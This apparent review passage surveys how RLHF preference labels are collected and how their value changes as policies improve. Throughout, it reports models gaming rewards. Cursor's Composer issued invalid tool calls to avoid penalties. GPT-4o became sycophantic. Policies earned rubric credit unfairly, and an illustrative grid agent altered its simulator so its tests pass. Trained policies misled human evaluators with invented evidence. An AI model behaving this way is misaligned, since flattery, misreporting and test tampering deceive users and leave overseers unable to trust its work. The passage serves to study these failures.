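Comparing each new answer with one from a fixed reference policy, roughly as the methods XPO and SELM do, is an obvious repair that fails when the reference policy is poor. Suppose the policy's usual answer has a reward of 0, and two better answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Each beats the usual answer more than 99.9% of the time, so these comparisons barely distinguish the two. In a direct comparison, the answer with the reward of 10 would win 88% of the time.

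The information a label gives about the difference between two scores is p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. An even match gives 0.25. A difference of 5 points gives about 0.0066, so about 38 such comparisons provide as much information as one even match. Comparing a much-improved policy with its starting version is useful for measuring progress but gives the reward model little information.

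Li and Yan's own algorithm compares an answer from the newest policy with one from the policy just before it, so the reference improves along with the policy. They measure its performance by regret, which is how far the policies fall short of the best one in total over T rounds. Their bound on regret grows in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and doesn't depend exponentially on any other quantity. When β is very small, this growth is close to √T. The bound on the average shortfall per round then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many labels.

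This guarantee can't tell us how many labels a language model needs, because part of the bound grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text, and the proof does not use a label on one answer to estimate the score of another. The result is still useful for choosing which pairs to compare. Both answers in a pair should have a chance of being good, and it should be uncertain which is better.

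Asghari and colleagues' rule comes close to this, because it measures uncertainty about the same pair that it sends to the rater. But it uses only 16 answers per prompt, all written by the current policy. If an excellent kind of answer has a probability of 0.1%, it will appear among the 16 only 1.6% of the time, or about once in a batch of 64 prompts. The method can find uncommon answers if they share features across prompts, but it cannot request a label for an answer the policy never writes.

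### Waiting for raters

Collecting 20,000 labels 64 at a time takes about 313 batches, and each must come back before the next begins. The waiting adds up to about 52 hours if people return each batch in ten minutes, and to most of a year if they take a day. Hiring more raters can shorten each wait, but the number of batches stays the same.

Ziegler and colleagues reduced the delay by keeping at least 1,000 labeling requests open at all times, but they still found continuous collection hard to run. Label collection, reward model training and policy training had to work as one system, so a bug in any part stopped everything. By the time they identified a careless labeler, some of that person's labels had already influenced the reward model.

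Quality checks also became less reliable as the policy changed. The labeling company mixed test questions with known answers into the real work, but these used the original model's writing, so labelers could tell them apart from the real comparisons once the policy's style had changed. In an earlier version that asked for scores from 1 to 10, labelers also adjusted their standards as they saw better answers, which made scores from different stages hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches was the better compromise. They blamed the limits of their results on poor label quality, which continuous collection had made worse.

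Uneven labeling speed causes another problem. Christiano and colleagues wanted many labels early in training and fewer later, but their contractors worked at irregular rates, and a burst of work produced many labels on nearly the same behavior. On most Atari games, human labels often did no better than a set of simulated labels 40% smaller, and they list the uneven labeling as one possible reason.

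A policy can keep training while it waits for new labels if slightly old ones are good enough. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling their online data a little did no harm, but shuffling it more lowered performance. This suggests that labels can arrive a few batches late without much loss, though they did not test a reward model learning from delayed human labels.

Labels can also be collected in larger batches. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that gathers unlabeled pairs until their labels are expected to increase the total information by a fixed percentage, then sends the most useful pairs to raters all at once. The batches get larger as the total grows, so the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The researchers prove that waiting to collect labels worsens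 their bound on regret by no more than a constant factor.

In the paper's experiment, a simulated cart learned to balance a pole using preferences computed from the task's own reward. The version that selected its comparisons needed far fewer labels than the others and performed best. But the proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the limit on the number of batches grows with the number of features. For a language model with 4,096 features, the limit would allow thousands of batches. Increasing the batch size over time is still useful, because early labels change the reward model more than later ones do.

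### When the policy's habits enter the labels

On-policy labels carry a risk that better scheduling does not remove. The policy generates both answers in every comparison, so people can choose only between answers it produces. If its better answers share an unwanted trait, people will reward that trait along with the quality.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to have this flaw. When a prompt contained the words "can you," about half the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI," while the rest were worse and didn't mention it. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked each set of four for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a labeled pair.

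Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. But when the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs with otherwise similar content, it preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time. In a separate survey, people who labeled the model's answers showed the same pattern, favoring the habit in 36.1% of pairs and disfavoring it in 1.3%.

Training with either PPO or DPO then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100% across a general set of prompts. Best-of-n raised it from 20% for a single answer to 60% for the best of 16, and also amplified nine other biases, including promoting a brand, claiming that one sex is superior and seeking self-preservation.

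The effect does not depend on a trigger phrase. In a version without one, 45.4% of single answers mentioned AI. Choosing the best of four raised the share to 81.6%, compared with the 91% expected if every answer that mentioned AI were better than every answer that didn't. Choosing the best of 16 raised it to 97.2%. When the link between mentioning AI and quality was weaker, selection still raised the share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the researchers removed the link, selection did not raise the share.

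Unbiased reward models did not solve the problem. Four public ones preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but they still amplified the habit under best-of-n because nearly all of the policy's good answers mentioned AI. The biased labels could also affect other policies. When Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models without the flaw on these labels, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

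The habit of mentioning AI spread as fast in the second and third rounds of labeling as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, most of the added pairs came from policies that mentioned AI in almost every answer, so both answers in a pair usually had the habit and the labels no longer favored it. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Specialized reward models involved the same trade-off between limiting the habit and improving the answers. The two that limited the habit reached win rates of 64% and 70% against the original policy, compared with more than 90% for one that let it spread completely.

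Hahm and colleagues created the link between a habit and quality themselves, so these experiments show its effects but not whether it arises in ordinary training. They also did not test continuous labeling. The mechanism requires only answers written by the policy, so it can also affect offline labels if the starting policy already has the habit.

Choosing pairs by disagreement would not reliably help. If the policy almost never writes a good answer without the habit, the 16 candidates will rarely include the comparison needed to separate the habit from quality. A team that suspects such a link could have people edit some answers to remove the habit, or take answers from another model, and collect labels on those pairs. GPT-4.1's preferences on answers with similar content show that such comparisons can reveal what comparisons among the policy's own answers do not. The policy would also need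 to train on the good answers without the habit, since even an unbiased reward model can only choose among the answers it receives.

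## Fresh feedback in deployed products

Companies that publish their schedules mostly collect labels in rounds, with a new batch every one to six weeks. They also get daily feedback that most researchers lack, from users reacting to the product's answers. This feedback costs almost nothing and usually concerns a recent policy, but training on it has caused some well-documented failures.

### Weekly batches in 2022 and 2023

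Bai and colleagues began with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from Anthropic's initial model, then collected 52,000 more on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually from 16 samples. In the last phase, they updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected another 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Their reward models had been least reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. The newest policies wrote answers that scored in that range. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, the researchers showed crowdworkers answers from several versions at once.

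Meta collected far more labels for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches that averaged about 101,000 each. Later batches were larger and included more pairs of answers close in quality. Meta collected labels on the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it was trained on. The reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

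The developers trained five successive versions of the policy. At first, each version learned only from answers written by the one before it, and the third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved the problem.

### Monthly versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, describes a Meta product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's developers built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, then released eight more, 19 to 41 days apart.

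Trained annotators provided the main training signal by comparing two answers and choosing the more engaging one. Some conversations came from users, and others came from annotators chatting with the characters. The developers also trained models to predict user behavior, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They gave these predictions a smaller role because the behavior data remained noisy even after filtering. Meta does not say how many comparisons each version required.

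The low accuracy of Meta's reward models on later batches came mainly from staleness. One model, trained on comparisons up to late September 2024, matched 72.5% of the September labels but only 57.2% of the labels in a batch collected 25 days later. Retraining with the October batch raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%, so the October comparisons were about as easy to learn as the September ones. Some of the initial drop may reflect how the developers produced the pairs, since they also used other models and rewriting prompts.

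Fresh prompts helped too. The developers trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on the latest version's conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much people use the product if they use it at all) and 1.6% higher breadth (how regularly they use it).

The developers used the same two measures to test each release. For seven days, about 10% of users received the new version while another 10% kept the current one. The table shows the results, along with how often two reward models preferred the new version's answers to its predecessor's. One reward model was trained on user conversations and the other on internal ones.

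| Version | Release | Win rate, user model | Win rate, internal model | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 19, 2024 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | Sep 11 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | Sep 30 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | Oct 25 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | Nov 25 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | Jan 5, 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
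| 14 | Feb 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | Mar 25 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, although version 8's breadth was slightly lower. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, four versions clearly improved on both measures and two more improved on one. Image generation, a new feature, accounted for nearly all of version 9's gain in breadth and was the main reason for version 10's. The table is good evidence that the development process as a whole worked, but it does not show how much of the gain came from fresh labels.

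### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest predicted win rate of any release, but its users engaged less than before. The developers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model based on user conversations. Version 12 also used too many emojis, so the developers changed their annotation guidelines and training data for later versions.

The internal reward model, which learned from different data, detected the problem, preferring version 12 to the old version only 43.7% of the time. A third reward model had a different design, reading both answers together before choosing, but it also learned from user conversations. It missed the problem and preferred version 12 66.8% of the time.

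After this failure, the developers decided to keep predicted win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. This cap limits the size of each step, much like a limit on KL divergence, but it measures the step by predicted improvement. The developers also treat a large gap between the user and internal models as a warning.

The 65% threshold has weak support. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and had the two largest gains in breadth, and version 14 came after the developers adopted the rule. The gap between the reward models better distinguishes the failed version, version 12, from the others. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. A single failure can't establish a reliable threshold for either measure, but a team can calculate both before any user sees the new version.

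### Small batches to recalibrate an automatic judge

A company that trains mainly on AI feedback still needs some fresh human labels to check its AI judges. Reflection, an American AI company, released an open-weight model called Beam in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting new human ratings every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts. Annotators compared answers from the latest versions of Beam with answers from similar outside models, and rated nine qualities such as correctness, focus and tone.

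Five people judged each pair, and the developers averaged the judgments of the three who agreed most. If each prompt had one pair, a batch would contain 1,000 to 1,500 overall judgments, little more than 1% of an average weekly batch for Llama 2. The developers used these judgments to recalibrate both the reward model and a separate judge that compared new versions of Beam.

The ratings showed that people's priorities changed as Beam improved. Annotators' overall preferences at first depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request. Coverage mattered less and focus mattered more in later versions, probably because most answers now covered the request, so coverage no longer separated good answers from better ones. A judge based only on early ratings would have kept favoring thoroughness when people wanted less padding.

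Human ratings did not prevent every failure. With the first training recipe, Beam's scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Stronger judges and better reference answers prevented the collapse, but progress soon stopped. Scores rose throughout training only after the developers also corrected specific exploits. One was a habit of asking unnecessary follow-up questions, which Beam had picked up from customer-service exercises. The developers penalized it with an automatic detector and used human labels to decide how much weight to give the detector.

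The final judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. If that test used about 300 pairs, its standard error would be nearly 3 points, so such a close match was partly luck, but it is still good evidence that the judge's prediction was close to the true rate.

*CharacterFlywheel* helps explain why several people should judge each pair in a test. Meta had three annotators label the same pairs. When a reward model was tested on one random label per pair, training seemed to raise its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. But training only on unanimous labels gave almost the same result as training on one random label per pair. A team can therefore train on single labels and save repeated judgments for its tests, at least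 for subjective qualities such as engagement.

### User reactions as labels

Users' reactions avoid the cost of annotators, but most messages receive none. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant. The training set contained 1 million examples, including 100,000 with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages, so only very large products can collect this many labels this way.

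The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not trained on this reward, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. They then added it to rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested the resulting models on users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
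|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The answers became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in emotional conversations such as role-play and relationship support. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not tried to leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation.

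The correlation of 0.95 came from models that had not been trained to increase predicted hearts, so it did not guarantee that predicted hearts would be a good training target.

Meta's character chatbot had similar problems. A model that predicted thumbs-up reactions broadly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. But users tended to react to the final answer rather than to useful clarifying questions, which taught the prediction model to favor long answers over questions. Reaction rates also varied between activities, so it could partly predict a reaction by recognizing romantic role-play instead of judging the answer. After version 12, the developers decided to use these predictions only to help select example answers, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

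### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure involving user reactions occurred at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

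The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

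OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new model. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' response.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

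More recent thumbs data would not have solved this problem. The live test also relied partly on thumbs reactions, so it could miss the same flaws as the new training reward. Meta's live test of version 12 was more useful because it measured users' behavior, while the reward model was trained mainly on annotators' choices. A release test is a stronger check if it measures something that training did not directly reward.

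OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers. It also committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user metrics looked good.

### New checkpoints every five hours

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has shortened the feedback cycle for its coding model, Composer, to about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on users' responses. In each cycle, the developers collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and convert users' responses into rewards. They then update the model, check it for major regressions and release it, which they can do several times a day.

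Users of the coding tool Cursor usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour, so its developers do not have to wait for hired annotators. They say the short feedback cycle keeps nearly all the data on-policy and reduces the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. The feedback is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of it. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

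Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, until the developers noticed and changed the reward. At Meta, by contrast, training on heart reactions roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. How often a model asks questions is therefore useful to monitor when it trains on user behavior.

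Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to detect, because people trying to get work done will not tolerate it for long. This is plausible for code that fails to run but less convincing for flattery, since the people who tested the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it. Even with the clarifying questions, the developers found the problem by monitoring the model's behavior.

### Approval and endorsement

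A thumbs-up records approval in the moment. Endorsement is a stronger standard because it depends on what a person would think after learning the consequences and reflecting. The two often agree, as when someone thanks an assistant for an answer that turns out to be correct.

User feedback may reflect users' priorities better than paid annotators' feedback does because, as Han and colleagues point out, annotators follow researchers' guidelines, whereas users have their own goals. They also found that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages people gave hearts on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active a week or two later. But satisfied people may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. Returning is also another form of engagement, and people can return to a product out of habit even if they wish they used it less.

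*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides more direct evidence against relying on approval. The study examined real conversations with AI for interactions that could disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or values. In every category studied, interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers warn that training on such ratings could encourage this behavior. The study covers only interactions that users chose to rate and does not show how many people would later regret them.

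Paid labels do not necessarily measure endorsement either. Meta asked annotators which character's answer was more engaging, so even a perfect model of their choices would predict only which answer they found more engaging. Beam's annotators also judged whether answers were correct and whether the tone was sycophantic. The instructions given to annotators can matter as much as whether the company pays for the labels.

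User feedback can better reflect what users endorse when it includes later outcomes. An edit that remains in someone's code has survived at least some use, although it may remain only because nobody checked it. For advice and companionship, a company could ask a sample of users a week later whether a conversation had helped them, then compare their answers with their original reactions. Quick reactions could replace many paid labels where the two usually agree, but where they differ, the company would need to pay for more careful judgments, however many reactions it has.

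## How more capable models change what a label is worth

As models improve, the value of a label can fall for three reasons. A stronger policy may exploit more of the reward model's mistakes, so the same labels support less training. Its answers may also be so similar in quality that people need many more comparisons to tell which are better. And people may consistently prefer wrong answers that look right, in which case more labels of the same kind will repeat the error.

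### Whether larger policies exploit rewards sooner

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

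If this held generally, a team could find its KL limit with a small policy and apply it to a large one. Wolf and colleagues cite the result to help justify using a small policy. But results from two policies that differ in size by a factor of five are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had found the opposite in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which used simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of at least 100. With five of the rewards, optimization lowered the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop came suddenly as the networks grew. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but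 larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck. The agents were far smaller than language models, and their rewards did not come from human labels.

Later results for language models are mixed. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing. The two smallest policies were still near their best after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. But when the judge answered directly, the largest policy kept improving until step 450 and reached the highest gold rating. The judge therefore mattered at least as much as the size of the policy. The comparison is also by training step, and a large policy may change more than a small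 one in each step.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares policies at similar KL divergences, using a training method that encourages varied answers. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies did not immediately collapse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak AI grader and found no effect of size. At every size, three stronger models all rejected about 39% of the newly awarded credit at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points.

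Larger models can exploit a reward less than smaller ones do. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that strongly favored refusals. A separate AI judge classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers as exploiting the reward, compared with 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, 54.9% of the larger model's answers were worse than its answers before this training.

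Model size may matter when an exploit takes skill, which would explain most of these results. Even a small model can refuse every question, but stopping a car to speed up traffic requires some understanding of how traffic flows. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which cheating appeared only above a certain model size.

Comparisons between finished models cannot settle the question, because the models also differ in training. On *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older, weaker one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with a version given additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9% respectively, but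 draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale. A team that moves to a larger policy should therefore measure its KL limit again.

### How much a perfect optimizer would need to be told

A theoretical result suggests that a capable enough agent would need far more preference information than any team collects. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold, which is lower than the value of a policy that knows nothing and does little harm, but higher than the value of expertly pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want.

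They prove that a safe reward function must contain at least this much information about people's preferences:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [ V log₂(V/U) + (1−V) log₂((1−V)/(1−U)) ]

Here V is the safety threshold, and U is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The quantity a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments.

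Suppose V is 0.5, U is 0.001 and a is one in a million. The expression in brackets is about 4 bits, so the reward function needs at least 4 million bits. A label provides at most one bit if the choice of pairs reveals nothing about people's preferences, so the team would need at least 4 million comparisons, almost three times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. If a random quarter of the labels were wrong, each would provide at most 0.19 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 21 million comparisons.

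The number is large because the agent cannot rely on any single good outcome being possible. It works down the reward function's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can achieve. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the agent passes about a million of them, so a very long stretch at the top of the ranking must be mostly good outcomes.

The proof, like the label limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement may stay just as large. They assume, however, that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If a group instead contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent could achieve at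 least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor 1/a would fall from a million to about 1.6. The size of the requirement therefore depends on how broadly a reward model can generalize, which the theorem does not determine.

The researchers illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Random changes would be unlikely to do such damage, because getting a harmful change accepted takes skill. Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), interprets catastrophe as an agent undoing the benefits of past human activity.

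The paper also proves that with any amount of preference information, however small, some reward function makes a sufficiently restrained agent better than one with no such information. A KL penalty or early stopping can provide the restraint. The requirement of millions of bits applies only when the team fixes the reward in advance. Continuing to collect feedback should reduce this requirement, because people can respond to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The paper does not calculate the size of the reduction.

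### Telling good answers apart

Even if a policy exploits nothing, measuring its progress takes more labels as its answers improve. Suppose people compare a new policy's answers with an old one's on n prompts, and the new policy wins a share p of the time. The 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √( p(1−p)/n )

When the policies are close, p is near 0.5, so n is about 0.96 divided by the square of the margin. Estimating the win rate to within 5 points therefore takes about 384 comparisons, and to within 1 point about 9,600.

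A team that wants to know whether the new policy is better at all needs more comparisons as the true win rate approaches 50%. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard 5% significance test:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Early in training, a few dozen comparisons may confirm a large improvement. Confirming a later improvement of one or two points could take more labels than some teams use to train the reward model. When Raychev and colleagues checked their results with a different AI judge, the policies trained by direct-answer judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%. The 95% interval ran from 41.7% to 63.1%, so they could not tell which policies were better. If the true win rate were 52.5%, reliably confirming that these policies were better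 would take about 3,100 comparisons.

Careless labels raise these numbers further. If labelers choose the wrong answer at random 25% of the time, a true win rate of 55% looks like 52.5%, and the team needs four times as many comparisons. Several comparisons on the same prompt also give less information than the same number on different prompts, because their results tend to be similar.

In training, evenly matched pairs are the most informative, but under the Bradley-Terry model, halving a small difference between two answers roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which is better. A reward model can partly reduce this need by learning from many prompts at once, as long as the qualities that make answers better are similar across prompts.

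### Errors that more labels do not remove

Averaging over many labels removes random mistakes but not the ones labelers share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes shared mistakes more common. It used two tasks with known correct answers to compare what people approved with what was right.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of this model, one with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to difficult problems. The researchers rewarded this model when its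 program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with only two or three simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The judges had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

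| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the policies' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, people's judgments became less accurate than coin flips. Collecting 100 times as many judgments would cut the random error to a tenth, but people would still accept about 48% of the wrong programs.

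Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the setup), not just a few gullible ones. In the reading task, the trained policies argued more consistently and used invented evidence more convincingly. In the programming task, incorrect programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

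When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards were probably the main cause. The experiment shows an effect of training rather than of model size, and the evaluators worked under time limits. Still, larger models may be able to argue better for wrong answers, so the problem could grow with capability.

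### Expert judges

Hiring people with more knowledge and giving them more time may not be enough to make labels reliable. Experts can catch errors that other people miss, though their labels cost more. But the evaluators in the reading study were already experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who had only three minutes.

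Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their study does not show how much expertise would help. An expert with enough time would probably reject many of the false claims that fooled the study's evaluators. This advantage disappears when checking an answer takes more time than the expert has, or when the answer concerns something no expert knows.

Experts also disagree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading 2026 models with medical and science experts who had judged whether answers met specific criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false detections. These scores were within the range of agreement among the human graders on two professional benchmarks. For narrow criteria like these, replacing a strong AI grader with one expert may not make the labels much more consistent. Experts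 may be more useful for choosing the criteria and investigating disputed answers.

### Written rubrics

A rubric divides a judgment into smaller questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular warning sign. It can make judgments more consistent and remind graders to check details they might overlook. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how reliable rubrics remain when a model is trained to score well on them, using about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. An AI grader checked each answer against its rubric, and a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the resulting score.

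With a weak grader, the policy learned to earn credit for criteria it had not met. By the end of training on medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the newly awarded credit. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise over time. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting answers that met only one of two conditions or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

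The rubrics were still flawed even with better grading. After training with the better grader on medical questions, judges using the rubrics preferred the new policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

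About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided a fault. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding material. Physicians' rubrics for another benchmark had a similar but smaller imbalance. A rubric stops working as a training target once it omits most of the policy's remaining faults. A few hundred overall comparisons can reveal a gap as large as the one in this study, and people can then read the losing answers to find the missing criteria.

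### AI assistance for human judges

Other models can help people check answers. Wen and colleagues list several methods, including dividing a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a model criticize the answer, and having two models debate it. The Skywork experiment with search engines, code and other models showed that such tools can improve labels.

Assistance works best when it gives people evidence they can verify, such as an input that makes a program fail. It fails when the assistant misses the same error as the labeler, or when it raises a false objection that the labeler cannot check. The programming evaluators could already run the code on their own tests, but training against simple tests had produced programs that often passed the evaluators' tests.

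Wen and colleagues say that most studies of assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Their results with a detector that reads a model's internal activity show why such tests matter. The detector separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the policies from Wen and colleagues' own experiments. A team should therefore test any form of assistance on real wrong answers from its current policy and measure how many of those answers people still accept.

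### Automatic checks

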